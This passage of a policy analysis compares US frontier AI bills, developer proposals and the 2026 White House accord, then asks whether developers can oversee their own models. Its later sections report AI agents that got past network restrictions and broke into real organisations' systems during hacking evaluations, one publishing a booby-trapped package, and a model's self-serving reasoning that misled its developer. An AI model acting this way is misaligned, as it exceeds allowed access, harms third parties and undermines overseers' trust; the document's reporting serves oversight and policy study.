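The bill limits executive power as well as adding to it. It makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration had cited such a risk to justify the June 2026 export controls on Mythos, it would have had to use the procedure, explain itself in writing and notify Congress within three days.

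It is less clear that the Secretary would learn of a danger in time. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, though the referral does not oblige the Secretary to act. Only very large developers have verifiers, so for all others the warning would have to come from the developer's own reports or from outsiders.

### What the FRONTIER Act omits

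The Under Secretary would have no subpoena power and no right to inspect a developer's offices or computers. For very large developers, the Under Secretary could partly make up for this by ordering an extra assessment at any time and reading the verifier's unredacted reports and supporting materials. For smaller developers, the Under Secretary would depend mainly on what the companies send in. The Attorney General could obtain documents through a lawsuit, but someone would first need enough evidence to bring one.

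The FRONTIER Act omits the money that the June draft authorized for CAISI and provides only a fee to cover the cost of registering large developers. Congress could fund the new office in a spending bill. The office's size would affect whether Commerce could do the work, but the text doesn't indicate how large the sponsors intend it to be.

The FRONTIER Act also omits the draft's whistleblower protection, which would have given employees their jobs back, with double back pay, if they suffered retaliation for reporting violations. An employee can still send a confidential report to the Under Secretary, who must read developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. An engineer who doubted management's account of an incident would be a valuable source for an office without investigators, but the bill gives that engineer no new protection against dismissal.

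### Can Congress leave the details to verifiers?

The FRONTIER Act depends on private experts being able to judge whether safety practices are adequate, and on Commerce officials acting on what they learn. King defends this arrangement, arguing that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. He argues that Congress should instead set rules for the verifiers and let them compete on quality.

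Many advocacy groups want government to do more of the work itself. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote that "the government, not AI companies" should set binding safety standards. The letter was about Senate legislation, but its argument also applies to a House bill under which developers choose their own risk thresholds.

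Supporters can fairly answer that the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements and can refuse a license to a verifier with poor methods. Those requirements must address every topic on the bill's list, but they could be strict or nearly empty. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would decide much of what the groups and the companies are arguing about.

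### Warner's bills: access without approval

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the bill as a plan for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models, with voluntary reporting of incidents. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

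Under the bill, the NSA could not stop the release. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the agency would share guidance with the developer, which could decide whether to make changes. The bill also defines frontier models by what they can do. That definition could cover a company like Cedar, but developers would be less certain in advance whether the bill applies to them than they would be with a compute threshold.

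Warner has separately proposed an AI Safety Board, with access to models 45 days before release.

The Secure AI Development Act relies on developers to fix serious flaws that the NSA points out, but a company racing a competitor might release its model anyway. The government would still know about the flaw and could warn the owners of vulnerable systems before the release. Such warnings would be most useful against hacking, where the NSA has the most expertise and defenders can repair their software. They would be less useful against biological weapons, because the public would still need a vaccine.

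### Kill switches

Two proposals deal mainly with stopping a model. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a "kill switch" bill. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The House bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

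A kill switch is useful only if someone notices the danger in time and the developer still controls the copies doing the harm. It cannot shut down copies that others run from stolen or published weights. But the leading American companies run their best models largely on computers they control or rent, where a switch could work. Engineers would find it hard to build one during an emergency, so requiring developers to prepare has value even if no Secretary ever orders a shutdown.

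If Congress passed both bills as introduced, the House bill would conflict with the FRONTIER Act because it would let Homeland Security order shutdowns, a power the FRONTIER Act would reserve for Commerce. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorize a shutdown order on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to the Commerce procedure. Lawmakers would have to choose one department or write a rule for sharing the power.

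### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department. Developers above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those that released a model without complying would face a penalty of $1 million a day.

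The Senate bill covers a wider range of harms than the House bill. The Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists serious erosion of civil liberties, labor markets or economic competition as an "adverse AI incident." The department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

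All this assumes that government testers can measure such dangers before release. That is plausible for hacking ability, but testers can learn little in a laboratory about how a model will affect the labor market. According to Biometric Update, the White House objected that heavy regulation slows innovation. Supporters can point to the high compute threshold and the seven-year limit. The administration also weakened its own objection in June 2026, when it used export controls to hold up leading models with less warning than a standing program would have given.

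### The Senate negotiations

Senators from both parties were close to introducing another bill in September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that talks around the Senate Commerce Committee had produced a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

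A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Congress does not have to list the precautions, but someone must be able to say what a reasonable frontier developer would have done. In medicine, courts can compare a doctor with the rest of the profession. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and if they all neglect the same precaution, their common practice is a poor guide. Courts can still find a whole industry careless, as American judges have done since at least the 1930s, when they held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios. The larger problem is that such rulings usually come after the harm. The power to block a model is meant to address the danger beforehand, but the government would need its own information and tests to do that.

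### The Sanders-Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would have Congress make the most important decision itself. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

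Reason objects to the ban in its headline. A ban requires lawmakers to describe a forbidden system well enough for inspectors to recognize it before it exists, and traits broad enough to catch an early superintelligence may also describe products already on sale. The sponsors could reasonably answer that if people could not control such a system once someone had built it, a law that waited for the finished system would be useless, so the law has to prohibit some earlier step. This justifies precursor rules, but the sponsors would still need to show that each listed trait leads toward superintelligence and is not simply a feature of useful software.

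### The five tasks, bill by bill

A dash marks a task outside a proposal's main reported provisions.

| Proposal | Setting the standard | Obtaining information | Testing | Allowing or stopping | Imposing consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary sets minimum rules; developers write frameworks | Under Secretary, through reports; auditors and verifiers, inside companies | Developers; verifiers assess the very large ones | Developers, unless the Commerce Secretary suspends a model | US and state attorneys general, through the courts |
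| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Nobody; NSA guidance is voluntary | NSA | NSA | Developers | Federal fines for withholding access |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Congress requires a means of shutdown | – | – | Homeland Security Secretary can order a shutdown | – |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Congress, later, from an Energy Department plan | Energy Department | Energy Department | Developers, once they have complied with the program | Federal penalty of $1 million a day |
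| Senate negotiators' draft | Congress, through a duty of care | – | – | Federal government can block a model | – |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | – | – | Congress, through the ban | Department of Artificial Intelligence |

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law, and the Senate negotiations had not produced one either. The House sent the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025.

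Warner tried a faster route for his AI safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the IRS. Warner promised to keep pushing the AI bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). By then, this version of his bill and the others had about a month left to pass, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported.

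## What developers, the White House and policy groups propose

On June 2, 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law. Anthropic published a stricter one eight days later. The White House accord came in September, and in November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits that went beyond either June plan. Most of these proposals would let outsiders examine a developer's models or controls, but few would let anyone outside the company stop a release.

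### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules. It asks Congress to base a national law on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and to have that law override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism".

Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure the weights of unreleased models and hire an outside auditor every year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the law would also protect whistleblowers.

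The blueprint would require companies to report only critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". OpenAI's own agents were getting past network restrictions that spring while still in training and evaluation, so the rule would probably not have required the company to report these incidents.

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have the largest role. OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another Cabinet-level official. Once CAISI had the skill and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards within a period set by statute, then recommend changes. It could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to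 publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

If CAISI ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test their models. For example, CAISI might have three teams and a statutory limit of 30 days, with each evaluation occupying one team for the full period. If five developers submitted models in the same week, two of the models could legally be released without a government test.

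A developer would still have some reason to wait for the evaluation to finish. OpenAI's proposal would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation, so a company that released its model at the deadline might lose government customers until the evaluation was complete. That would matter to a company with large federal contracts but hardly at all to one that sells mainly to consumers.

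OpenAI opposes a veto because it says a new institution needs time to become competent, and because safety depends on several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". The first point is sound, since an agency that had to approve every model before it knew how to test them would either approve them without proper checks or delay them all. But OpenAI would not make the evaluations compulsory until CAISI was competent, and CAISI still could not block a model after that. Inexperience is a reason to postpone a veto, but it does not explain why a capable CAISI should never have one.

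Tests before release would also miss what happens inside a company. OpenAI therefore proposes periodic assessments by private organizations that CAISI certifies. The assessments would focus first on powerful models in internal use and on recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI that accelerates AI development. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that CAISI would develop one with the companies it was measuring. Khan also questions the need for a private market in assessments, since there are only about five frontier developers and a government team might start sooner and be more independent.

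Developers would decide what to redact from their public reports to protect security and trade secrets. Khan says the yearly audit would not correct excessive redactions because it tests whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its report is complete. Khan suggests that developers also file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would see unredacted records, but only at very large developers.

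### Anthropic's framework

The framework Anthropic published on June 10 would give the government legal authority to "block or deter" the release of a model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals. OpenAI's blueprint would not give the government this authority. Anthropic also asks for safeguards against misuse of the authority. On June 12, with no such law in place, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

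A government that "blocks" a release makes the decision before the public can use the model, while one that "deters" leaves the decision to the company and punishes it afterwards for a bad one. Khan reads the framework as a Federal Aviation Administration-style testing regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. Reversal works for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it does little once people have downloaded the weights.

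Anthropic would apply its rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must also either earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These rules would fully cover two of the hypothetical companies in the previous section, Birch and Cedar. Birch, which spent $12 billion and sold nothing, would qualify on spending alone, but it has only light duties under the FRONTIER Act. Cedar, whose best model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, is not covered by the FRONTIER Act at all.

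The penalties would suit Birch less well because it has no revenue. Anthropic wants fines based on a company's global annual revenue that rise with repeated violations. Such fines remain effective as a company grows, but Birch's would be zero. Congress would need to add a minimum fine or base the penalty on spending.

Developers would test their own models, publish a summary of the results and report regularly on their models' overall risks. At least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of that work. The evaluator might not run new tests, however, and Anthropic's summary does not assign testing before release to a federal agency. The government might therefore have to decide whether to block a model based on evidence that the developer produced and a private evaluator checked. The comparison with aviation raises a concern here, because the Federal Aviation Administration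 relied on Boeing in much the same way when it certified the 737 MAX.

Anthropic says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve. A law based on its proposal might therefore be much like one based on OpenAI's in the first years. The companies differ more over state laws. OpenAI proposes overriding them once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic would support this only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the safety functions it covers.

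### Amodei's essays

Both June plans focus on a model's public release, while Amodei's autumn essays deal with the period before it. The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI development. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

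Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay, turns these ideas into an outline for legislation with five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits, to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier as a whole

The wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one is a speed limit of this kind. A company that used each new model to build the next could complete at most four to six such steps a year, however fast its models worked. The wait would also give evaluators time to study each model before the company used it to build a successor.

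The limit would be hard to enforce from outside, because a company can break it without releasing anything. Someone would have to see which model the engineers were using and for what. Embedded evaluators could look for this in the company's internal records, which is a reason to combine them with the wait. Written reports might come too late, because the FRONTIER Act would normally have large developers summarize the risks of internal use every three months. A model could therefore complete a 60-day wait before the government had read anything about it.

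A sixty-day waiting period would also do little good if evaluators found a serious problem just before it ended and nobody could extend it. Amodei's outline would let the government block training as well as release, which could prevent this if the officials with that power received the evaluators' findings in time.

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps on its own. In September it committed to embedded evaluators, and it has begun working with them. Amodei describes several further actions as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hopes to formalize them. Anthropic can reverse these steps until a law or contract formalizes them. They are still useful as a trial, because after a year of such arrangements legislators would know more about how much an embedded evaluator can see and how often the evaluator and the company disagree.

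Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious commitment, but outsiders have no measurement that would show when the company had reached that point. The 60-to-90-day wait is easier to hold a company to, because anyone with access to its records can count the days.

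### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, Altman and Brockman published a post calling on AI developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under the post's two principles, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

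The post favors perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure of capability. Better models have lower scores. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a document probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

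Perplexity takes little compute to measure and usually changes smoothly as models improve, which makes it attractive for setting thresholds. But developers would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Training after the prediction stage can also add skills, including dangerous ones, without lowering the score. Perplexity also does not show how a model compares with people, because language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2022.

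OpenAI seems to recognize that a number alone is not enough to set a limit. According to Constantin, the post ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity would then be the scale, and some other test would have to determine where on it to set the limit. The post does not specify where the limit would be, who would check that developers obey the limits, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

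Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They want shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for legal certainty so that companies could share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Permission to agree to limit their products would have to go beyond that request, and probably only Congress could give it.

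### The White House accord

The September 29 accord is less demanding for developers than any of these plans, but six companies have signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the accord's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

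Each company undertakes to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
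3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The accord's first layer applies during training, so it would have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In this respect, the accord covers more than the incident reports in OpenAI's blueprint.

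If an auditor then found that a company's monitoring missed some of its agents, the auditor would tell the board committee, which would be expected to have management repair the system. The accord names nobody else who could act if the committee did nothing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also has no penalty or enforcer. Under its four layers, reports go to the board, and companies do not have to publish their findings or send them to the government.

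The law already requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have similar layers of checks on their accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required managers to assess internal financial controls and companies to have independent audit committees. Chief executives must also certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The accord includes similar committees and audits, but no legal consequences.

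The promise may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceptive practices, and it has used this power against firms that broke public promises about privacy. It would have to show that a broken safety promise misled customers about something that mattered to them. The commission could not use that power to make a company adopt better controls than the company had promised, and under the accord, companies decide what good controls are.

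### The case for the accord

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies had strong reasons to keep to it, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, adding that the companies would also be "policing each other". House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, and said the leaders who signed it would provide the necessary oversight and transparency.

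The administration's other reason is that regulation might slow a technology it regards as central to American power. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to "stifle" it, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An accord is also faster than legislation. Six rival companies accepted this one in a day, while Congress had passed none of the frontier bills. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Experience with the four layers could help Congress write such a law.

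Trump's point about incentives is persuasive for harms that a company would have to pay for, such as a leak of its customers' data, but weaker for the largest risks. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly raising money that week at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its shareholders could lose all of that but no more, and a catastrophe could cost everyone else more. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and shareholders would bear only a small part of such a loss.

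The accord also depends on executives and directors acting on what their staff tell them. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of independent directors could help if it receives such warnings and is willing to overrule management.

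The signatories and officials disagreed about how much the accord settled. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Although they have accepted this duty, they have not made themselves accountable to anyone who could penalize them for neglecting it.

The administration has not relied only on moral pressure. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* describes it as setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence". The outlet also reported that Emil Michael of the Pentagon vowed to use export controls if AI companies did not cooperate with the government. A company that ignored the accord might therefore be penalized, and the accord gives it no way to predict or appeal that decision. The FRONTIER Act would offer more protection, because an official who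 suspended a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk would have to give written reasons and a hearing.

### Regulating companies or models

The accord binds named companies, whatever models they are training. Most of the legislative proposals apply once a model passes a compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued for basing regulation on the company instead. A developer's duties would depend on a feature of its business, such as how much it spends on AI research and development.

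They first argue that training compute is a less reliable measure of a model's capabilities than it used to be, because models can become more capable by reasoning longer about a question, without a larger training run. Companies also continually change their models and combine them with other software, so a law that regulates each model has to define when a modified one counts as new.

Many of the risks also arise from how a company operates. Thieves can steal the weights of an unfinished model, employees can sabotage it, and the company can use it internally for months before release. A rule about the company's security and management would cover all its models. If the rule applied only above a high spending threshold, it would also spare most small firms.

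This approach can miss developers who copy an expensive model for little money. The Stanford team that imitated ChatGPT for less than $600 would not have come near any plausible spending threshold. Their model was harmless, but a cheap copy of a model with dangerous skills might not be. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries, which is why the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

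A law can use more than one trigger. Anthropic's framework covers a company only if it has done a large training run and also meets a revenue or spending condition. ARI's August 2026 blueprint also combines a compute threshold with a spending condition. ARI would eventually replace the compute threshold with a capability test, which could catch an unusually dangerous model from a smaller developer if the regulator also lowered the spending condition.

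### The five tasks, proposal by proposal

A dash marks a task outside a proposal's main reported provisions.

| Proposal | Setting the standard | Obtaining information | Testing | Allowing or stopping | Imposing consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress, building on state laws; CAISI writes standards for assessments | CAISI and certified assessors; the public, through reports | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | Developers | Law would provide penalties and preserve liability; enforcer not named |
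| Anthropic's framework | Congress; developers write their own safety frameworks | The public, through reports; a designated agency, on security | Developers, with an independent evaluator's review | Government can block or deter a deployment | Fines linked to global revenue |
| Amodei's November principles | Congress | Embedded evaluators | Developers and outside testers | Government can block training or release | – |
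| Altman and Brockman's post | Developers, by agreement | – | – | Developers, once they have shown sufficient safeguards | – |
| White House accord | The six companies | Board committees | Internal teams; external auditors check the controls | Companies | – |

### Where the proposals disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over who can stop a release. Under OpenAI's blueprint and the accord, only the developer can. Anthropic would let the government block a release, and Amodei would extend that power to training. The choice depends partly on whether it is worse for an official to keep a safe and useful model from the public or for a company to release a dangerous one. Officials can later approve a model they wrongly blocked, but a dangerous release may be impossible to reverse, particularly if the developer has published the weights. Delay can also harm people, because holding up a model that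 finds software flaws keeps it from those trying to repair them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ about who tests, with OpenAI giving the government a larger role. CAISI would examine the model itself and might find a hacking skill that the developer had missed. Anthropic's independent evaluator would review the developer's evaluations. An auditor under the accord would check whether the controls worked as intended, and could truthfully report that they did even if nobody had tested for the skill. A regulator expected to overrule a developer would be in a stronger position if it had both the testing and the decision, but OpenAI gives the government only the testing, and Anthropic gives it the decision without clearly including the testing.

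Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may go ahead if a review before release is not finished in time. Altman and Brockman's post would make the developer wait until it has shown that its safeguards are sufficient before it crosses a threshold, however long that takes. The FRONTIER Act has no review before release, but a provisional order suspending a model expires after 45 days at most. If an official has not issued a final order by then, the official loses the power to keep the model off the market.

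American drug law uses both rules. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. The trial involves a limited number of people under supervision, and the company can stop it. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, even if the agency misses its target date.

Congress could make a similar distinction for frontier models, though OpenAI's deadline rule does not. If a review ran late, a developer might be allowed to offer the model on its own servers to a limited group of customers, since it could still withdraw access. It would have to wait for the review to end before publishing the weights, because it could not recall them.

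## Whether developers know enough to check their own models

OpenAI's June blueprint and the White House accord both leave the decision to release a model with the company that made it. The argument for this is that developers should do the overseeing because they have the model, the training data, the engineers and the earliest view of any problem, all of which good oversight requires.

Amodei wants outside checks, but his November essay gives a good reason to think the developer's position matters. He writes that the risk of people misusing a model depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them, while the risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully they train it and how well they can look inside it.

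The argument has two gaps. A developer can share its access, so the need for access does not by itself determine who should use it. The argument also assumes that a company with the evidence will notice what matters and interpret it correctly. Several events in 2026 cast doubt on that assumption.

### What only a developer can see

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows much more than the other about something that affects them both. George Akerlof's 1970 example was the used car, whose seller knows its faults while the buyer has to guess. A wary buyer can decline the car, but people whom a frontier model could harm often have no way to avoid the risk.

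Developers get some of what they know about a model from their training records, which show what it tried during training and what it was rewarded for. Someone who tests only the finished model can observe its behavior but can't see how that behavior developed.

Even the model's abilities can be hard to establish from outside. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, using the kind of remote connection that customers' programs use. Such a test can show the upper limit of a model's ability only if the hardest tasks are clearly beyond it. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not establish a limit. It judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, relying partly on a small amount of extra evidence that Anthropic chose to share.

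Outsiders know least about models that a company has not released. In July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. Such a model can write code and run experiments inside the company for months, and help build its successor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the figure that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business.

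The companies' published rules cover little of what happens before a release. OpenAI wrote a governance framework in May to meet Californian and European requirements. It covers models the company has deployed externally, but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases". Calvin says Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use, which Amodei defends as necessary flexibility. Outsiders therefore learn about internal use mainly when the companies invite them in, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did early in 2026 when they took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. The study became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

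### The search of 141,006 test runs

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents within a day.

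In each one, Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve hidden data. It was told it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, it did have access, and it broke into the systems of three real organizations. Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was online.

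The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't either. This partly supports making developers responsible for oversight, since the victims had missed the intrusions and no regulator had the transcripts. But Anthropic had kept some of those transcripts for about three months without discovering what they contained.

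The number of runs partly explains why. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person about twelve years of full-time work. Anthropic instead used AI agents to search them and had its answer in a day. It could have looked earlier with little effort, but it had no reason to until a competitor's publication gave it one.

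The quick search also missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for an independent investigation by METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but the method would not find misconduct that left no signs of internet access.

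The UK's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, found a further case through its own testing. It ran Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times, and in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does, so government testers make mistakes too. Still, discovering the behavior required access to the model but not to the developer's training records.

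### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behavior and its developers' intentions). Claude had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence of what Claude believed.

By September it had changed its view, after running experiments on the transcripts. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that it was on the real internet should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context,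 were also much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned selectively in favor of finishing its task and had been reckless about the harm. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own words. It was also less reassured than before by another model, which had stopped its attack when it realized the target was real. When researchers reran that transcript, the model kept attacking most of the time.

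Anthropic had given Congress the gentler explanation in a letter that it later walked back, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to the list that Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled this better. Members of Congress had no transcripts to check the letter against, and lawmakers who have only the developer's account will receive any mistakes in it too.

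Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and the record probably makes it look worse than companies that have searched less or disclosed less. But its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The company has added one and says other gaps probably remain.

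Another lapse came from a setting meant for internal use, not from the difficulty of understanding models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the setting switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons in conversations between Claude and the contractors who help to train it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with this access at roughly 50,000. The setting also switched off logging, so reviewers received no alerts. Sending a forbidden request through a contractor's account could have revealed the fault, and an outside inspector with a checklist might have found it in the first week.

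### METR's review of the risk report

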